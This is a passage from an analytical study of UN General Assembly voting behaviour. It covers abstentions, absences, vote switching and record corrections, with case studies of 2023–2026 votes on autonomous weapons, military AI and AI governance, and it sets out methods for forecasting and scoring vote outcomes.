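Abstention looks like a real middle position here, but the order follows dependence on nuclear weapons rather than the general scale from Russia's side to the United States' side. Russia and the United States are far apart on that general scale, yet both voted no, while Austria, which lies between them, voted yes. A one-dimensional model would have trouble with that pattern.

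Coding an abstention as the midpoint between yes and no works less well when the state's reason for abstaining has nothing to do with the question. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the AI scientific panel's members because of one Russian expert on the list. Coding that abstention as 0 would place Ukraine halfway between the United States, which opposed the panel itself, and the 117 states that approved the list.

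A researcher can check the coding on a larger set of votes by comparing yes votes with everything else, then no votes with everything else. If the same characteristics of states explain both splits, a single scale is reasonable. If alliances explain who abstains and weapons explain who votes no, abstention should have its own category.

### States that lose their vote

About 10 percent of the entries in the Assembly's voting data are absences. The conference paper *Your Silence Speaks Volumes* (Coggins and Morse 2022) studies them using roll-call data for 1990–2014, and an expanded analysis published in 2024 extends the data to 2021. Both separate states that could not vote from states that apparently chose not to.

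Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that owes at least two full years of dues loses its vote, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. The rule hurt poor states most in the 1990s, when peacekeeping costs rose sharply. In 1995 every member had to pay at least 0.01 percent of a bill of about $4 billion, so even the poorest owed around $400,000. Between 1990 and 2021, 62 countries lost their vote for at least part of a year.

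Coggins and Morse estimate that being far enough behind on dues raised the probability of missing a vote by about 6 percentage points, after they controlled for income, civil war, coups and other causes. Without these controls, the estimate was about 20 points. Much of the apparent effect of unpaid dues therefore comes from the poverty that goes with them.

The paper's analysis shows that countries had unpaid dues in nearly half of the cases in which they missed more than half the votes in a year. It does not support the abstract's broader claim that nearly half of all absences are due to the Assembly's own actions.

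Absences caused by arrears are the easiest kind for a forecaster to handle. The Secretariat lists the states in arrears each December, and they begin losing their votes in January. A forecaster can remove them from the model before a vote, then put back any that pay or receive an exemption.

A state that has lost its vote can still sponsor a draft resolution. Venezuela was among eight countries that lost their vote over unpaid dues in January 2022, and it lost its vote again in 2023. The United Nations list of 2025 committee results includes Venezuela among the sponsors of a draft on outer space, but not among the 177 states that voted on it. Unpaid dues would explain its absence from the vote better than a change of position.

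### Staying away on purpose

A delegate's motive is not directly observable, so both analyses count an absence as strategic if the state voted on another resolution the same day. By this measure, roughly three in ten absences look deliberate, or about 3 percent of all entries.

The expanded analysis also uses a stricter rule, which counts an absence as strategic only if the state voted earlier that day. This excludes delegates who arrived late. The average falls from 6.2 strategic absences per resolution to 4.3, or about a fifth of all absences.

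One of the clearest cases came in December 1995, when the Assembly urged an end to nuclear testing after tests by France and China. Both countries lobbied against the resolution. Forty-four states abstained, and another 22 missed the vote although they voted on other texts that day. Fourteen of those 22 voted on the resolutions immediately before and after this one.

Absence attracts less attention than abstention because UN summaries and news reports usually leave out absent states. A prominent state's absence may still be noticed. When Israel missed the 2014 vote on Crimea, it blamed a strike at its foreign ministry, and US officials reacted angrily.

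The United States also gave other governments a reason to stay away, because its annual report on voting agreement left out absences until 2022. A state that agreed with Washington on two of ten important votes would have scored 20 percent, but it could have raised its score to 40 percent by skipping five of the eight votes on which they disagreed. A State Department official told Coggins and Morse that all five permanent members of the Security Council probably encourage small states facing competing pressures to stay away.

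The voting data fit this account, although the effects are small. Between 1990 and 2014, when the State Department called a vote important, the probability of a strategic absence rose by about half a percentage point for states that were not US allies and fell by a similar amount for allies.

The expanded analysis also compares votes on which the United States and Russia took opposite sides. The odds of a strategic absence were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high when the United States voted yes and Russia no, and fell by a factor of about 1.3 when the positions were reversed. Its explanation is that an absence does less damage than an abstention to a resolution the United States supports. Abstentions showed no such pattern, which suggests that governments torn between Washington and Moscow are more likely to be absent than to abstain.

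Even so, the estimated rise in the probability of an absence was only 0.2 percent across all states and 0.4 percent among the poorest quarter. That is less than one extra absence in a typical vote. The effect matters for understanding how governments handle pressure, but it would barely change a forecast of the total.

The effect on ideal points may be larger. Coggins and Morse re-estimated them twice, first treating strategic absences as abstentions and then as votes with the United States. Both changes moved the estimate for the United States. Neither treatment is obviously right, since a state might skip a vote to please Washington or to avoid offending Moscow.

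### Accidents that look deliberate

The weakness of the same-day rule is that delegates also miss votes by accident. The United Nations list shows this in two votes on single paragraphs of a 2025 draft about nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. The committee kept each paragraph by 155 votes to 5, with 6 abstentions. The Central African Republic missed the vote on one and voted yes on the other, and Tuvalu did the reverse. The rule would count both absences as strategic, but it is hard to see what either state could have gained.

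Delegates have many chances to miss a vote. In 2025, governments requested 160 votes in the First Committee on drafts or parts of drafts, according to a United Nations account of the plenary. After a Second Committee vote on a draft the same year, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia said they had meant to vote yes, according to a United Nations list.

The rule also misses some deliberate absences. Outside the autumn season, the Assembly often holds only one vote in a day, including at special sessions on crises. A state absent from that vote has no other vote that day to be present for, so the rule can't classify its absence.

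### Who missed the AI votes

Turnout in 2025 suggests that most delegations missing from the paragraph votes on autonomous weapons skipped them as a matter of routine, not to avoid the subject. If states had been avoiding it, fewer should have taken part in votes on the most disputed paragraphs. According to Reaching Critical Will's tallies, 152 to 153 states took part in the votes on the three paragraphs with the most no votes and abstentions, compared with 150 to 152 on the three with the fewest. The vote on the text as a whole drew 169 states.

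Strategic absence is more plausible in the vote on AI in nuclear command. In committee, 167 states voted on the draft, while 177 to 180 voted on three other nuclear drafts the same day. Its turnout was the lowest of any nuclear resolution in both committee and plenary. The Central African Republic missed the committee vote on AI but voted that day for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. It later voted no on the AI text in plenary, so its absence in committee may have hidden opposition.

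Most absent states did not oppose the texts. Combined turnout on the three military texts of 2025 was 16 higher in plenary than in committee. Yes votes rose by 15, and the remaining increase was a no vote from the Central African Republic. These are net figures, so a few states may have moved in opposite directions. Still, a forecaster guessing how an absent state would have voted on military AI should usually guess yes.

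The vote on the scientific panel had far more absences. A United Nations summary gives the result as 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, which leaves 72 members with no recorded position. The United States had called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and asked for the vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Some governments may have stayed away to avoid opposing Washington in public.

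But the vote took place in February, when many delegations are less active and new voting bans have just begun. The August 2025 vote on the Commonwealth of Independent States, which had nothing to do with AI, had 59 absences. Most of the 72 absent states may therefore have missed the February vote for ordinary reasons. Only ten states missed the vote on the Russian draft in November, although the United States and Russia were openly competing for votes. That fits the finding that absences become less common when Russia votes yes and the United States votes no.

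### Reasons for abstaining on autonomous weapons

In 2023, China, Israel and Türkiye explained their abstentions on autonomous weapons partly by saying that the CCW was the right forum. India voted no and made nearly the same argument. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea also preferred the CCW but voted yes.

Governments disagreed about whether a General Assembly discussion in New York would help the CCW talks in Geneva. Australia thought that a report by the Secretary-General could give the talks new momentum. India called parallel processes a duplication of effort, and China expected a new discussion in the Assembly to do harm. The forum a government prefers is therefore a poor predictor of its vote by itself, and it is more useful to know whether the government thinks the two forums compete.

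China's paragraph votes suggest that it had concerns beyond the choice of forum. According to the United Nations summary, it abstained on every paragraph put to a vote except the one about the challenges raised by new military technology, so it abstained even on the paragraph that directed the work toward the CCW's expert group. China also complained of confusion in the text between "lethal autonomous weapons" and "autonomous weapons". The distinction matters because the broader term could cover more of the systems governments are building.

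Türkiye considered weapons without meaningful human control undesirable and contrary to humanitarian law, but thought existing law should be enough to deal with them. It also wanted an agreed definition, a concern Iran shared. Iran also objected to references to human rights and to a conference that had excluded some states.

Later votes help separate these reasons. China and Türkiye voted for the military AI text in committee in 2025, so they were not rejecting every Assembly discussion of the subject, which supports the forum explanation. But both still abstained on the 2025 autonomous weapons resolution, even though it left the main work with the CCW. By then the text also asked the CCW to complete elements of an instrument, which gave governments that wanted no new rules a stronger reason to withhold support. For both countries, mild opposition to binding rules now seems at least as likely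 an explanation as an objection to the forum.

The Gulf states split in 2023. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained, while Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar neither abstained nor voted no. The Saudi delegate spoke after the vote but discussed a different draft, on ammunition. The United Nations summary records no explanation from the Emirates.

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also voted differently on individual paragraphs. The summary names the states that voted no or abstained on three paragraphs, including the one that put autonomous weapons on the next year's agenda. Saudi Arabia abstained on all three, and the Emirates on none. Saudi Arabia's reservations appear broad and steady, since it has also abstained on the general military AI texts, where the role of the CCW is not the issue. The Emirates' reservations appear slight, and it did not abstain again in the 2024 plenary.

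### Nuclear command, the panel and the Russian draft

Few of the 44 states that abstained on AI in nuclear command gave a reason in their own name. Of these 44, only China, India, Japan and Pakistan appear on Reaching Critical Will's list of explanations. None of the 29 abstaining NATO members does. Those members have very different views on other disarmament questions, so their identical votes suggest a shared concern about the alliance's reliance on nuclear weapons.

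These abstentions were also milder than some other votes on nuclear weapons that autumn. On AI in nuclear command, 8 states voted no and 44 abstained, while on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 44 voted no in committee and 12 abstained. The totals alone don't show that the same states switched from no to abstaining, but they do show that governments would vote no on a nuclear text when they objected strongly enough. Many of the abstaining states seem to have accepted the idea of human control but disliked how Mexico's draft expressed it.

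The Assembly voted on all 40 names for the scientific panel together, so Ukraine could not reject only the Russian expert. Ukraine abstained and gave that expert's inclusion as its reason, according to the Associated Press.

Zambia said it abstained on the Russian draft because poorer countries lacked secure funding to join the next global dialogue. This is a complaint about unequal access, which is close to the draft's own stated aim. It is also a convenient reason for a country that may not want to choose between Russia and Western governments, and one vote isn't enough to rule out that motive.

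The other 46 abstentions could have many causes. The text contained little that was new. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), reports that the draft included a commitment to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. It names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, a narrow group for a draft about wider access to AI. Some states may have liked the aim but not wanted to side with those sponsors. A similar draft from Brazil or Kenya would be a good test of this, since a government that objected only to the sponsors should support it.

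### Which abstentions could become yes votes

An abstention is easiest to change when the government has named something that the sponsors can provide. Zambia asked for money, so a resolution with secure funding for delegates from poorer countries could win its vote, and perhaps the votes of other developing countries with the same problem. If Zambia still abstained, it would look more likely that competing partners were the reason.

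Some states abstain because they object to a draft's wording. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the nuclear command resolution but backed one of its operative paragraphs, so a softer draft might win them over. The other NATO members that abstained may wait until the alliance's three nuclear powers, which all voted no, accept a text.

A state that objects to a resolution's forum or sponsor may change its vote when either one changes, but only if that objection was the real reason for its vote. South Africa had already shown that it could support a resolution despite disliking one paragraph. China and Türkiye had their preferred forum in 2025 and did not change their votes, so sponsors should not count on their support. Saudi Arabia is even less likely to change its vote, because it has abstained repeatedly without stating a demand that sponsors could meet.

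Ukraine would probably vote yes on a different list of experts, but the current panel's term runs until February 2029. Ukraine's vote on the next AI governance text will depend on what the text says and who sponsors it.

Sponsors of autonomous weapons resolutions who only want more yes votes should focus on absent states. In the December 2025 plenary, 7 states abstained and 16 did not vote. Some of those 16 may have lost their voting rights, but the turnout figures suggest that most of the rest would have voted yes if they had been present.

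## Why states change their votes

Between December 2024 and December 2025, the number of yes votes on autonomous weapons in the plenary fell only from 166 to 164, but at least twelve states acted differently. Argentina, Burundi and the United States joined the states that voted no or abstained, Israel moved from abstaining to voting no, and eight others stopped abstaining. A forecast that every state would repeat its 2024 vote would have been wrong about all twelve.

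Vote switching can mean three things. A state may vote differently when a text returns the next year, vote differently in plenary than in committee, or tell the Secretariat, once the result is known, that it had meant to vote differently. These changes have different causes, and only some of them show that a government has changed its policy.

### When a text comes back

In *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, Brazys and Panke followed 154 texts that came to a vote in more than one session between 1999 and 2010. They matched the texts by title, compared each state's vote with its previous one, and counted any switch between yes, no, abstain and absent as a change.

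The dataset contains 19,698 vote changes, about 10 percent of all individual votes. The vote total seems to include texts that came to a vote only once, which can't show a change, so the rate for repeated texts is probably nearer 15 percent.

Some states change their votes far more often than others. The United States changed about five votes per session, and China and India about three each. Vanuatu, São Tomé and Príncipe, Saint Lucia and Tuvalu each averaged more than 30 changes per session.

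Brazys and Panke estimated how wealth, political system and dependence on aid affect a state's chance of changing a vote. Wealth mattered most. A state with an income of about $150 per person had an 18.5 percent chance of changing any given vote, compared with 2.4 percent for the richest states. The chance was about 7 percent for the most democratic states and nearly 10 percent for the most autocratic.

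Their explanation is that poor governments can't work out a position on every text, so the vote often depends on which delegate casts it. In one of their more than 60 interviews, a diplomat said of small missions that "sometimes delegates here write their own instructions". Autocrats can change a position more easily because fewer people at home can block them.

Aid had no clear effect on the total number of changes. Brazys and Panke then separated a state's first change on a text from its repeat changes, and found that aid-dependent states made fewer first changes and more repeat changes. They argue that this fits vote buying, since a government might go back and forth as donors' offers change. But the effect is small. They estimate the chance of a repeat change at about 3.1 percent for a state with no aid and 3.9 percent for one whose aid equals 30 percent of its economy.

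Missed votes could also produce this pattern. A state that votes yes every year but misses one vote counts as changing twice, once when it is absent and again when it returns. States missed 12 percent of the votes they could have cast, and poorer states miss more. A better test of vote buying would leave absences out.

Larger states seem to change their votes more deliberately, as they less often change again on the same text. Of China's 28 changes, 25 were its first on a given text. The same was true of 36 of the United States' 53 changes, but only 125 of The Gambia's 361.

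A change of wording is sometimes enough to change a vote. A leaked US cable from 2009 describes a resolution on small arms that the United States had opposed alone the year before. The sponsors accepted two American edits, and the United States voted for the text and co-sponsored it. Because Brazys and Panke matched texts by title, their count can't distinguish cases like this from a real change of policy.

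### Between committee and plenary

The First Committee and the plenary usually vote on the same wording a few weeks apart, so a difference between the two tallies must come from something else. Any change in the number of yes votes has two parts:

Change in yes votes = (states won over − states lost) + (yes voters who arrived − yes voters who left)

States that are won over or lost vote both times, but differently. Those that arrive or leave take part in only one of the two votes. For autonomous weapons in 2025, the figures were:

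| | Committee | Plenary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 156 | 164 | +8 |
| No | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Abstain | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Did not vote | 24 | 16 | −8 |

The lists of names show that attendance explains all eight extra yes votes. The same thirteen states voted no or abstained in committee and in plenary. Of these, only Burundi changed its vote, from abstaining to voting no. On military AI that year, the same ten states voted no or abstained both times, and none changed its vote. The yes vote rose by four, again because of attendance.

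In 2024, yes votes on autonomous weapons rose by five between committee and plenary, abstentions rose by two, and no votes stayed at three. Turnout rose by seven, so attendance alone could account for the difference, although a few states could also have switched their votes in opposite directions. In 2023, yes votes fell from 164 in committee to 152 in plenary. They were back at 161 in committee a year later, so absences are a more likely cause than a dozen states changing their votes and then changing back.

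By the same calculation, absences probably account for the fall from 166 to 164 votes in favour between the two plenary votes. If the eight states that stopped abstaining all voted yes in 2025, and Argentina, Burundi and the United States had all voted yes in 2024, the resolution gained five votes from changed positions and lost seven through absences. Syria and Ukraine, two of the eight, didn't vote on the text in committee and may have missed the plenary vote too, which would make the gain smaller. Even so, the resolution probably gained more supporters than it lost.

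Some of those gains were partial. The United Nations list of committee results for 2025 shows that Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted yes on the whole text but abstained on at least three of its paragraphs. Estonia supported all three. Ethiopia, which had abstained on military AI in 2024, voted yes on the whole text in 2025 but abstained on seven of the 14 paragraphs put to a vote. A forecast based only on votes on the whole text would underestimate the chance that Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ethiopia go back to abstaining.

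### Corrections after the result

Delegations can correct the record of their positions after a vote, but corrections don't change the result. The practice dates from 1954, when Costa Rica, El Salvador and Syria missed a vote on eleven American airmen held in China and said later that day how they wanted their positions recorded. When UN members discussed giving absent states a second chance to vote, most feared that some would miss the first vote on purpose and then join the winning side.

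Heraty and Kilby's *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN* examines these corrections for 7,137 plenary decisions between 1960 and September 2024. It is an unfinished draft, so its estimates may change.

Corrections are rare, with 5,894 among about 1.2 million individual entries, or about 0.5 percent. Roughly three-quarters came from states that had missed the vote. States corrected nearly 4 percent of their missed votes, but only about 0.13 percent of the votes they had cast.

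The table shows what states said they had meant to do, in percent, with uncorrected votes for comparison.

| | Yes | No | Abstain | Not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the vote, then corrected (4,495) | 90 | 3 | 7 | — |
| Voted, then corrected (1,399) | 38 | 11 | 45 | 6 |
| Never corrected (about 1.19 million) | 72 | 7 | 12 | 9 |

Heraty and Kilby first tested whether corrections look like repairs to honest, random mistakes. If they did, the corrected positions should have split in the same proportions as the votes nobody corrected, but they clearly didn't. About five in six of the states that took back a yes vote said they had meant to abstain, roughly double the share that random mistakes would produce.

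This result doesn't rule out honest mistakes, because mistakes need not be random. A delegate may be more likely to confuse two similar paragraphs than to vote yes on a text the government strongly opposes. On 24 December 2024, the Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours, 38 of them by recorded vote. Three states appear to have made honest mistakes on the same paragraph. Belgium and Finland said afterward that they had abstained but had meant to support it, and the United States said it had voted yes but had meant to oppose it.

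States that correct missed votes tend to be richer, larger and more democratic, so they are likely to have staff who notice a mistake and report it. This is also consistent with the missed votes being honest errors. Richer states miss fewer votes as well.

If haste caused most mistakes, delegates should correct more votes on busy days, but they corrected fewer. Heraty and Kilby suggest that delegates may have missed some votes on those days on purpose, or that nobody noticed the mistakes among so many votes.

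**Reputation.** The best evidence that states care about their reputation comes from voting blocs. Heraty and Kilby sorted states into up to six blocs based on the previous year's votes. A state that departed from its bloc, including by not voting, was about 2.2 percentage points more likely to file a correction, which is a large difference given that the average rate is only half a percent.

A government may file such a correction to show its partners that it is still loyal. But a vote that differs from its usual bloc's is also more likely to be a mistake, and a state would want to correct a mistake whatever its partners thought. Heraty and Kilby acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

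A missed vote was about twice as likely to lead to a correction if the state had voted on something else that day. Some governments may wait to see which side wins before taking a position, but a delegation that was in the hall that day is also more likely to notice that it missed one vote.

There is little sign that pressure from the United States causes many corrections. Absent states were about 1.2 percentage points less likely to file a correction when the State Department had listed the vote as important.

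Heraty and Kilby also looked at how often absent states later corrected the record to side with the United States. When China and Russia didn't oppose the United States, absent states were about 2.9 percentage points more likely to do this on important votes than on other votes. When the major powers were divided, the difference was only about 0.2 points. American pressure should matter most on divided votes, so it doesn't explain this pattern well. A correction would also do little for a country's official score, because the State Department's annual report uses the original votes.

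Honest error is the simplest explanation for most corrections, and loyalty to a bloc may explain some of the rest.

### While the voting board is open

Heraty and Kilby studied only corrections filed after the result, not changes made while voting was still open, so their research is not evidence that states switch at the last minute to protect their reputation. The voting record includes only the votes on the board when the machine locks, so it would not show that a delegate had pressed yes, looked at the neighbors' votes and changed to abstain. Testing the claim would require recordings of the board during each vote.

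The outcome of a vote can depend on when voting closes. At a plenary meeting on a human rights text on 15 December 2025, a vote on an amendment tied at 74 to 74, according to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts. Gabon then said it had meant to vote yes, which would have carried the amendment.

Delegates disagreed about when to hold the second vote, and the Assembly voted to postpone it by 76 to 75, with 2 abstentions. The American delegate then said the US delegation had instructions to vote against the delay. If the voting board had shown that vote, the motion would not have had a majority. The Secretariat ruled that the numbers on the board stood.

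No autonomous weapons or military AI vote has been close enough for one state's mistake to matter.

### Corrected AI votes

The Secretariat's list of First Committee results for 2025 includes the corrections that delegations sent in. It shows none for the votes on the full draft resolutions on autonomous weapons, military AI and AI in nuclear command. At the average rate in plenary, three votes would produce about three corrections, but corrections tend to cluster, so finding none isn't remarkable. Heraty and Kilby mention one budget resolution in December 2024 that drew 18.

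The corrections on other drafts seem to fix ordinary mistakes. Cabo Verde missed a vote on the treaty banning nuclear tests and said it had meant to vote yes. Estonia abstained on a nuclear disarmament paragraph it had meant to support. Canada voted for a report on the UN Disarmament Commission and later said it had meant to abstain.

The list covers only the committee, so it leaves out any corrections to the plenary votes.

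### The American reversal

The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025. According to *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), the American delegation objected that the resolution could lead to a global system of central control over a critical technology and over American forces. It also argued that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation.

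These objections were mostly about where the process might lead, since the 2025 text added only informal exchanges in Geneva.

Both the text and the American administration changed between the two votes, so either could explain the reversal. The United States seems to have objected to much more than the new meetings. In separate votes on 14 paragraphs, it opposed eight, abstained on five and supported one. It cast the only vote against three of the eight.

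The test ban resolution is better evidence that the change of administration mattered. The United States voted against it in 2020, during President Trump's first term. No state opposed it in 2024, under President Biden, and the United States alone voted no in 2025, after Trump returned. The United States said that several paragraphs conflicted with its policy or were under review, and that it was not seeking to ratify the treaty.

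The United States also turned against texts that had nothing to do with AI. According to Bjertén and Varella, it asked for votes on three drafts that the committee had recently been adopting by consensus, and opposed all three. The drafts concerned an arms race in outer space, disarmament and development, and environmental rules in arms control agreements. A new administration could explain all of these reversals, but a new objection to military AI cannot.

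The United States voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons while defending the CCW's central role, but voted against the 2025 resolution. Its preference for the CCW can't explain the change, because the 2025 text still left the main work there. The text's new request for elements of an instrument might explain it.

In 2025 the United States voted against the resolution as a whole but for its first operative paragraph, which the committee kept by 142 votes to 0, with 10 abstentions. It also cast the only vote against one preambular paragraph. The reversal was real, but smaller than the overall votes in 2023 and 2025 imply, because the United States had strong reservations when it voted yes and still supported part of the text when it voted no.

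### Argentina leaves the yes column

In 2024 Argentina neither voted against nor abstained on the texts on autonomous weapons and military AI. In 2025 it abstained on both and voted against the text on AI in nuclear command.

Argentina's first votes on AI after President Javier Milei took office in December 2023 were consistent with its earlier ones. Argentina changed its position a year later, at the same time as the United States. This timing suggests that the new US position mattered more than Argentina's own election, although Milei's government was probably more willing than its predecessor to follow the United States.

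However, Argentina voted the same way as the United States on only five of the 14 paragraphs of the military AI text. Argentina supported three paragraphs, abstained on nine and opposed two. It voted for one paragraph that the United States opposed and abstained on another that the United States supported.

The pattern on other subjects was similar. Argentina, Israel and the United States cast the only three votes against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. But Argentina voted for the test ban resolution and the outer space text, both of which the United States opposed.

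Argentina could have copied more of the United States' votes if it only wanted to please Washington. It seems to share some of the American objections and to be more willing to act on them when the United States does too. If so, its next vote would depend partly on who governs in Washington, as well as in Buenos Aires.

### How much changes of government explain

Earlier findings conflict on how a new leader affects a state's votes. According to Heraty and Kilby, Dreher and Jensen found in 2013 that countries often moved closer to the United States after a change of leader, mainly on votes that Washington considered important. Brazys and Panke cite 2014 work by Smith that found the opposite.

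A change of leader may matter less than a change in who supports the government. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll found in 2015 that foreign policy was most likely to shift when a new leader relied on different groups in society than the previous leader did. Democracies were generally steadier, partly because legislatures limit what a new leader can do. But a president usually doesn't need the legislature's approval to change a UN vote, so this limit may have little effect on Assembly resolutions.

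Brazys and Panke's own results give little support to the idea that new governments change their votes more often. The odds of a changed vote were about 16 percent lower after a change of regime. Their measure covers changes of political regime rather than ordinary elections, so this result is weak evidence about a case like the American one.

The AI votes include several changes under the same government:

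| State | Change | New government between the votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Military AI: yes in 2024, no in 2025 | Yes |
| Syria | Autonomous weapons: abstained in 2024, did not vote in committee in 2025 | Yes |
| Argentina | Autonomous weapons: neither opposed nor abstained in 2024, abstained in 2025 | No |
| Israel | Autonomous weapons: abstained in 2024, no in 2025 | No |
| India | Autonomous weapons: no in 2023, abstained in 2024, yes in committee in 2025 | No |
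| Ethiopia | Military AI: abstained in 2024, yes in 2025 | No |

Syria's case is hard to interpret. The Assad government fell in December 2024, days after the plenary vote. In 2025 Syria didn't vote in committee on either text, although it voted on another draft the same day as the military AI vote. The new authorities may have wanted to avoid taking a position, or may not have had one yet.

India moved from no to yes on the autonomous weapons resolution in two steps, under the same prime minister. In 2025 it still abstained on the resolution's first and third operative paragraphs. Its shift looks more like a slow reassessment of the resolution than the effect of an election.

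Six eastern European states abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024, and four of them voted yes in committee a year later. Six separate changes of government are unlikely to explain why states moved together, which also suggests a cause outside domestic politics. The war in Ukraine was still going on when those four switched, so the wording of the new text probably helped bring them back.

A change of government explains the most important reversal, by the United States, but few of the others. The test ban votes suggest that the United States could return to voting yes just as quickly if the next administration treats military AI as the Biden administration did. Argentina might then follow, even without a change in its own government.

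## Building and testing a forecast

A forecast of an Assembly vote should give each state a probability of voting yes, abstaining or voting no. Forecasters can start from earlier votes on similar texts and adjust for what has changed. They also need to check whether the forecast is more accurate than guessing "yes" for every state. The author calculated the error counts, scores and probabilities below from published votes, except where a source is named.

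### Finding the closest earlier text

The best starting point is usually the vote on last year's version of the same resolution, because totals on recurring texts can be very steady. In 2024, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*, the committee approved a text on international trade by 129 votes to 2, with 47 abstentions. The 2026 vote was 134 to 3, again with 47 abstentions. Both times, between 72 and 73 percent of the votes, counting abstentions, were in favor.

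If a text has always passed by consensus, the forecaster first has to ask whether there will be a vote. The First Committee voted on 49 of its 63 drafts in 2025, according to the United Nations, so a vote there is more likely than not. Consensus can end suddenly. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), says the committee adopted a text on the illegal trade in small arms without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. In October 2026 the text went to a vote and passed by 178 to 1, with only the United States against.

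A new text has no earlier version, and the most obvious vote to use in its place may be a poor guide. The table compares the vote on the Russian draft on AI governance with three earlier votes that a forecaster could have used. Figures are percentages of the states taking part.

| Text | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the AI panel, February 2026 | 97 | 2 | 2 |
| Rural poverty, December 2024 | 71 | 1 | 29 |
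| Russian draft on outer space, November 2025 | 68 | 4 | 28 |
| **Russian draft on AI, November 2026** | 43 | 26 | 31 |

Of the three texts, the one on the panel was closest in subject to the vote being forecast, but its result was the least similar. The other two had nothing to do with AI governance, yet their shares of no votes were close to the actual share. Chupilkin interprets the 52 votes against the rural poverty text as a whole bloc objecting, and much the same seems to have happened on AI.

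None of the three gave any warning of the 47 abstentions. Russia also sponsored the outer space draft, on which only seven states abstained, so its sponsorship alone can't explain the number of abstentions on AI.

### Starting from each state's last vote

The next step is to assume that each state will repeat its last vote on the closest text. For a plenary vote, this is usually the committee vote a few weeks earlier. If the state was absent from that vote, its most recent vote on an older version is the next best guide.

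Attendance needs its own estimate, because a state that would vote yes may not be in the hall:

P(recorded yes) = P(takes part) × P(yes if it takes part)

A state that attends 90 percent of votes and has a 95 percent chance of supporting the text when present has about an 86 percent chance of voting yes.

### Adjusting for wording, sponsor and government

Votes on single paragraphs help when the wording changes. In 2025 the First Committee voted separately on 18 paragraphs of a Japanese draft on nuclear disarmament. The whole draft received 145 yes votes, but support for the paragraphs ranged from 94 to 153, according to the official United Nations list. If sponsors copy one of those paragraphs into a new text, the vote on that paragraph is a better guide than the vote on the whole draft.

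The effect of a sponsor is harder to isolate. In November 2025 the First Committee approved an outer space draft from Egypt and Sri Lanka by 174 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. Russia's draft on the same broad subject passed by 119 to 49. The texts also differed, so the gap of 55 yes votes is at best an upper limit on how many the second draft lost because Russia sponsored it.

Some states react far more strongly than others to who sponsors a draft. Ukraine was the only state to abstain on the Egyptian and Sri Lankan draft, whose sponsors included Russia and Belarus. Ukraine may therefore withhold support even when Russia is one of many sponsors.

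After a change of government, a state's past votes are a weaker guide, but the change alone is not enough to predict how the new government will vote. According to Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine’s peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026), the Trump administration voted no on a Ukrainian text in February 2025, voted yes that December on one about the return of children, and abstained on another in February 2026. Until a new government has voted on the subject, it makes sense to spread the probabilities more evenly instead of assuming it will reverse the old vote.

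### When there is no earlier vote

Ideal points are most useful when a state has never voted on anything similar. A forecaster can take the discrimination and cutpoints from a comparable resolution and apply the probability formulas given earlier to the state's current ideal point.

A simpler method uses the votes of the states closest on the scale to the state being forecast. If six of its ten nearest neighbors voted yes on a comparable text, three abstained and one voted no, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are reasonable starting probabilities. The neighbors should come from a scale based on related subjects where one exists.

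### Turning the evidence into probabilities

Forecasters can base their confidence on how often states have repeated their votes. Across the 2025 texts on autonomous weapons and military AI, states voted no or abstained 23 times in committee and kept the same position in plenary 22 times. That is a repeat rate of 96 percent, but 23 cases from one year, several of them from the same states, are too few to justify that much confidence on a new text.

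One remedy is to add an imaginary case and divide it equally among the three choices. The probability of a repeat is then (22 + ⅓) / (23 + 1), or 0.93. This also ensures that no outcome has a probability of zero. The forecaster can raise the figure for a government that has explained a firm objection, or lower it for one that has named a demand the sponsors could meet.

Adding the yes probabilities of all states gives the expected number of yes votes. The uncertainty around that total depends on whether states vote together. Suppose 50 states each have an even chance of voting yes. The standard deviation of their total is about 3.5 votes if they decide independently and 25 if they all vote the same way. A forecast that ignores blocs will therefore give much too narrow a range for the total, even when every state's probability is right.

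### Scoring the result

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of an Assembly forecast because most votes are yes votes. Predicting "yes" for every state would have been right for 164 of the 177 participating states (93 percent) in the December 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, but for 79 of 183 (43 percent) on the Russian AI draft. *Community Structure in the United Nations General Assembly* (2010) warns that researchers must pay close attention to the Assembly's baseline of agreement, which sets its votes apart from those in the US Congress.

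Proportional reduction in error measures how many of the baseline's mistakes a forecast removes:

PRE = (baseline errors − forecast errors) / baseline errors

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that makes as many mistakes as the baseline scores 0, and one that makes more has a negative score. The table shows scores for both votes, using a baseline that forecasts a yes vote from every state. States with no earlier position count as forecast to vote yes.

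| Vote | Forecasting rule | Errors | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, plenary 2025 | Yes for everyone | 13 | 0 |
| | Repeat the 2024 plenary vote | 10–12 | 0.08–0.23 |
| | Repeat the 2025 committee vote | 1 | 0.92 |
| Russian AI draft, committee 2026 | Yes for everyone | 104 | 0 |
| | Repeat the AI panel vote | 100–104 | 0–0.04 |
| | No for the 49 opponents of Russia's outer space draft, yes for the rest | at least 55 | at most 0.47 |

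*Author's calculations. The range for 2024 depends on whether Syria and Ukraine voted in December 2025.*

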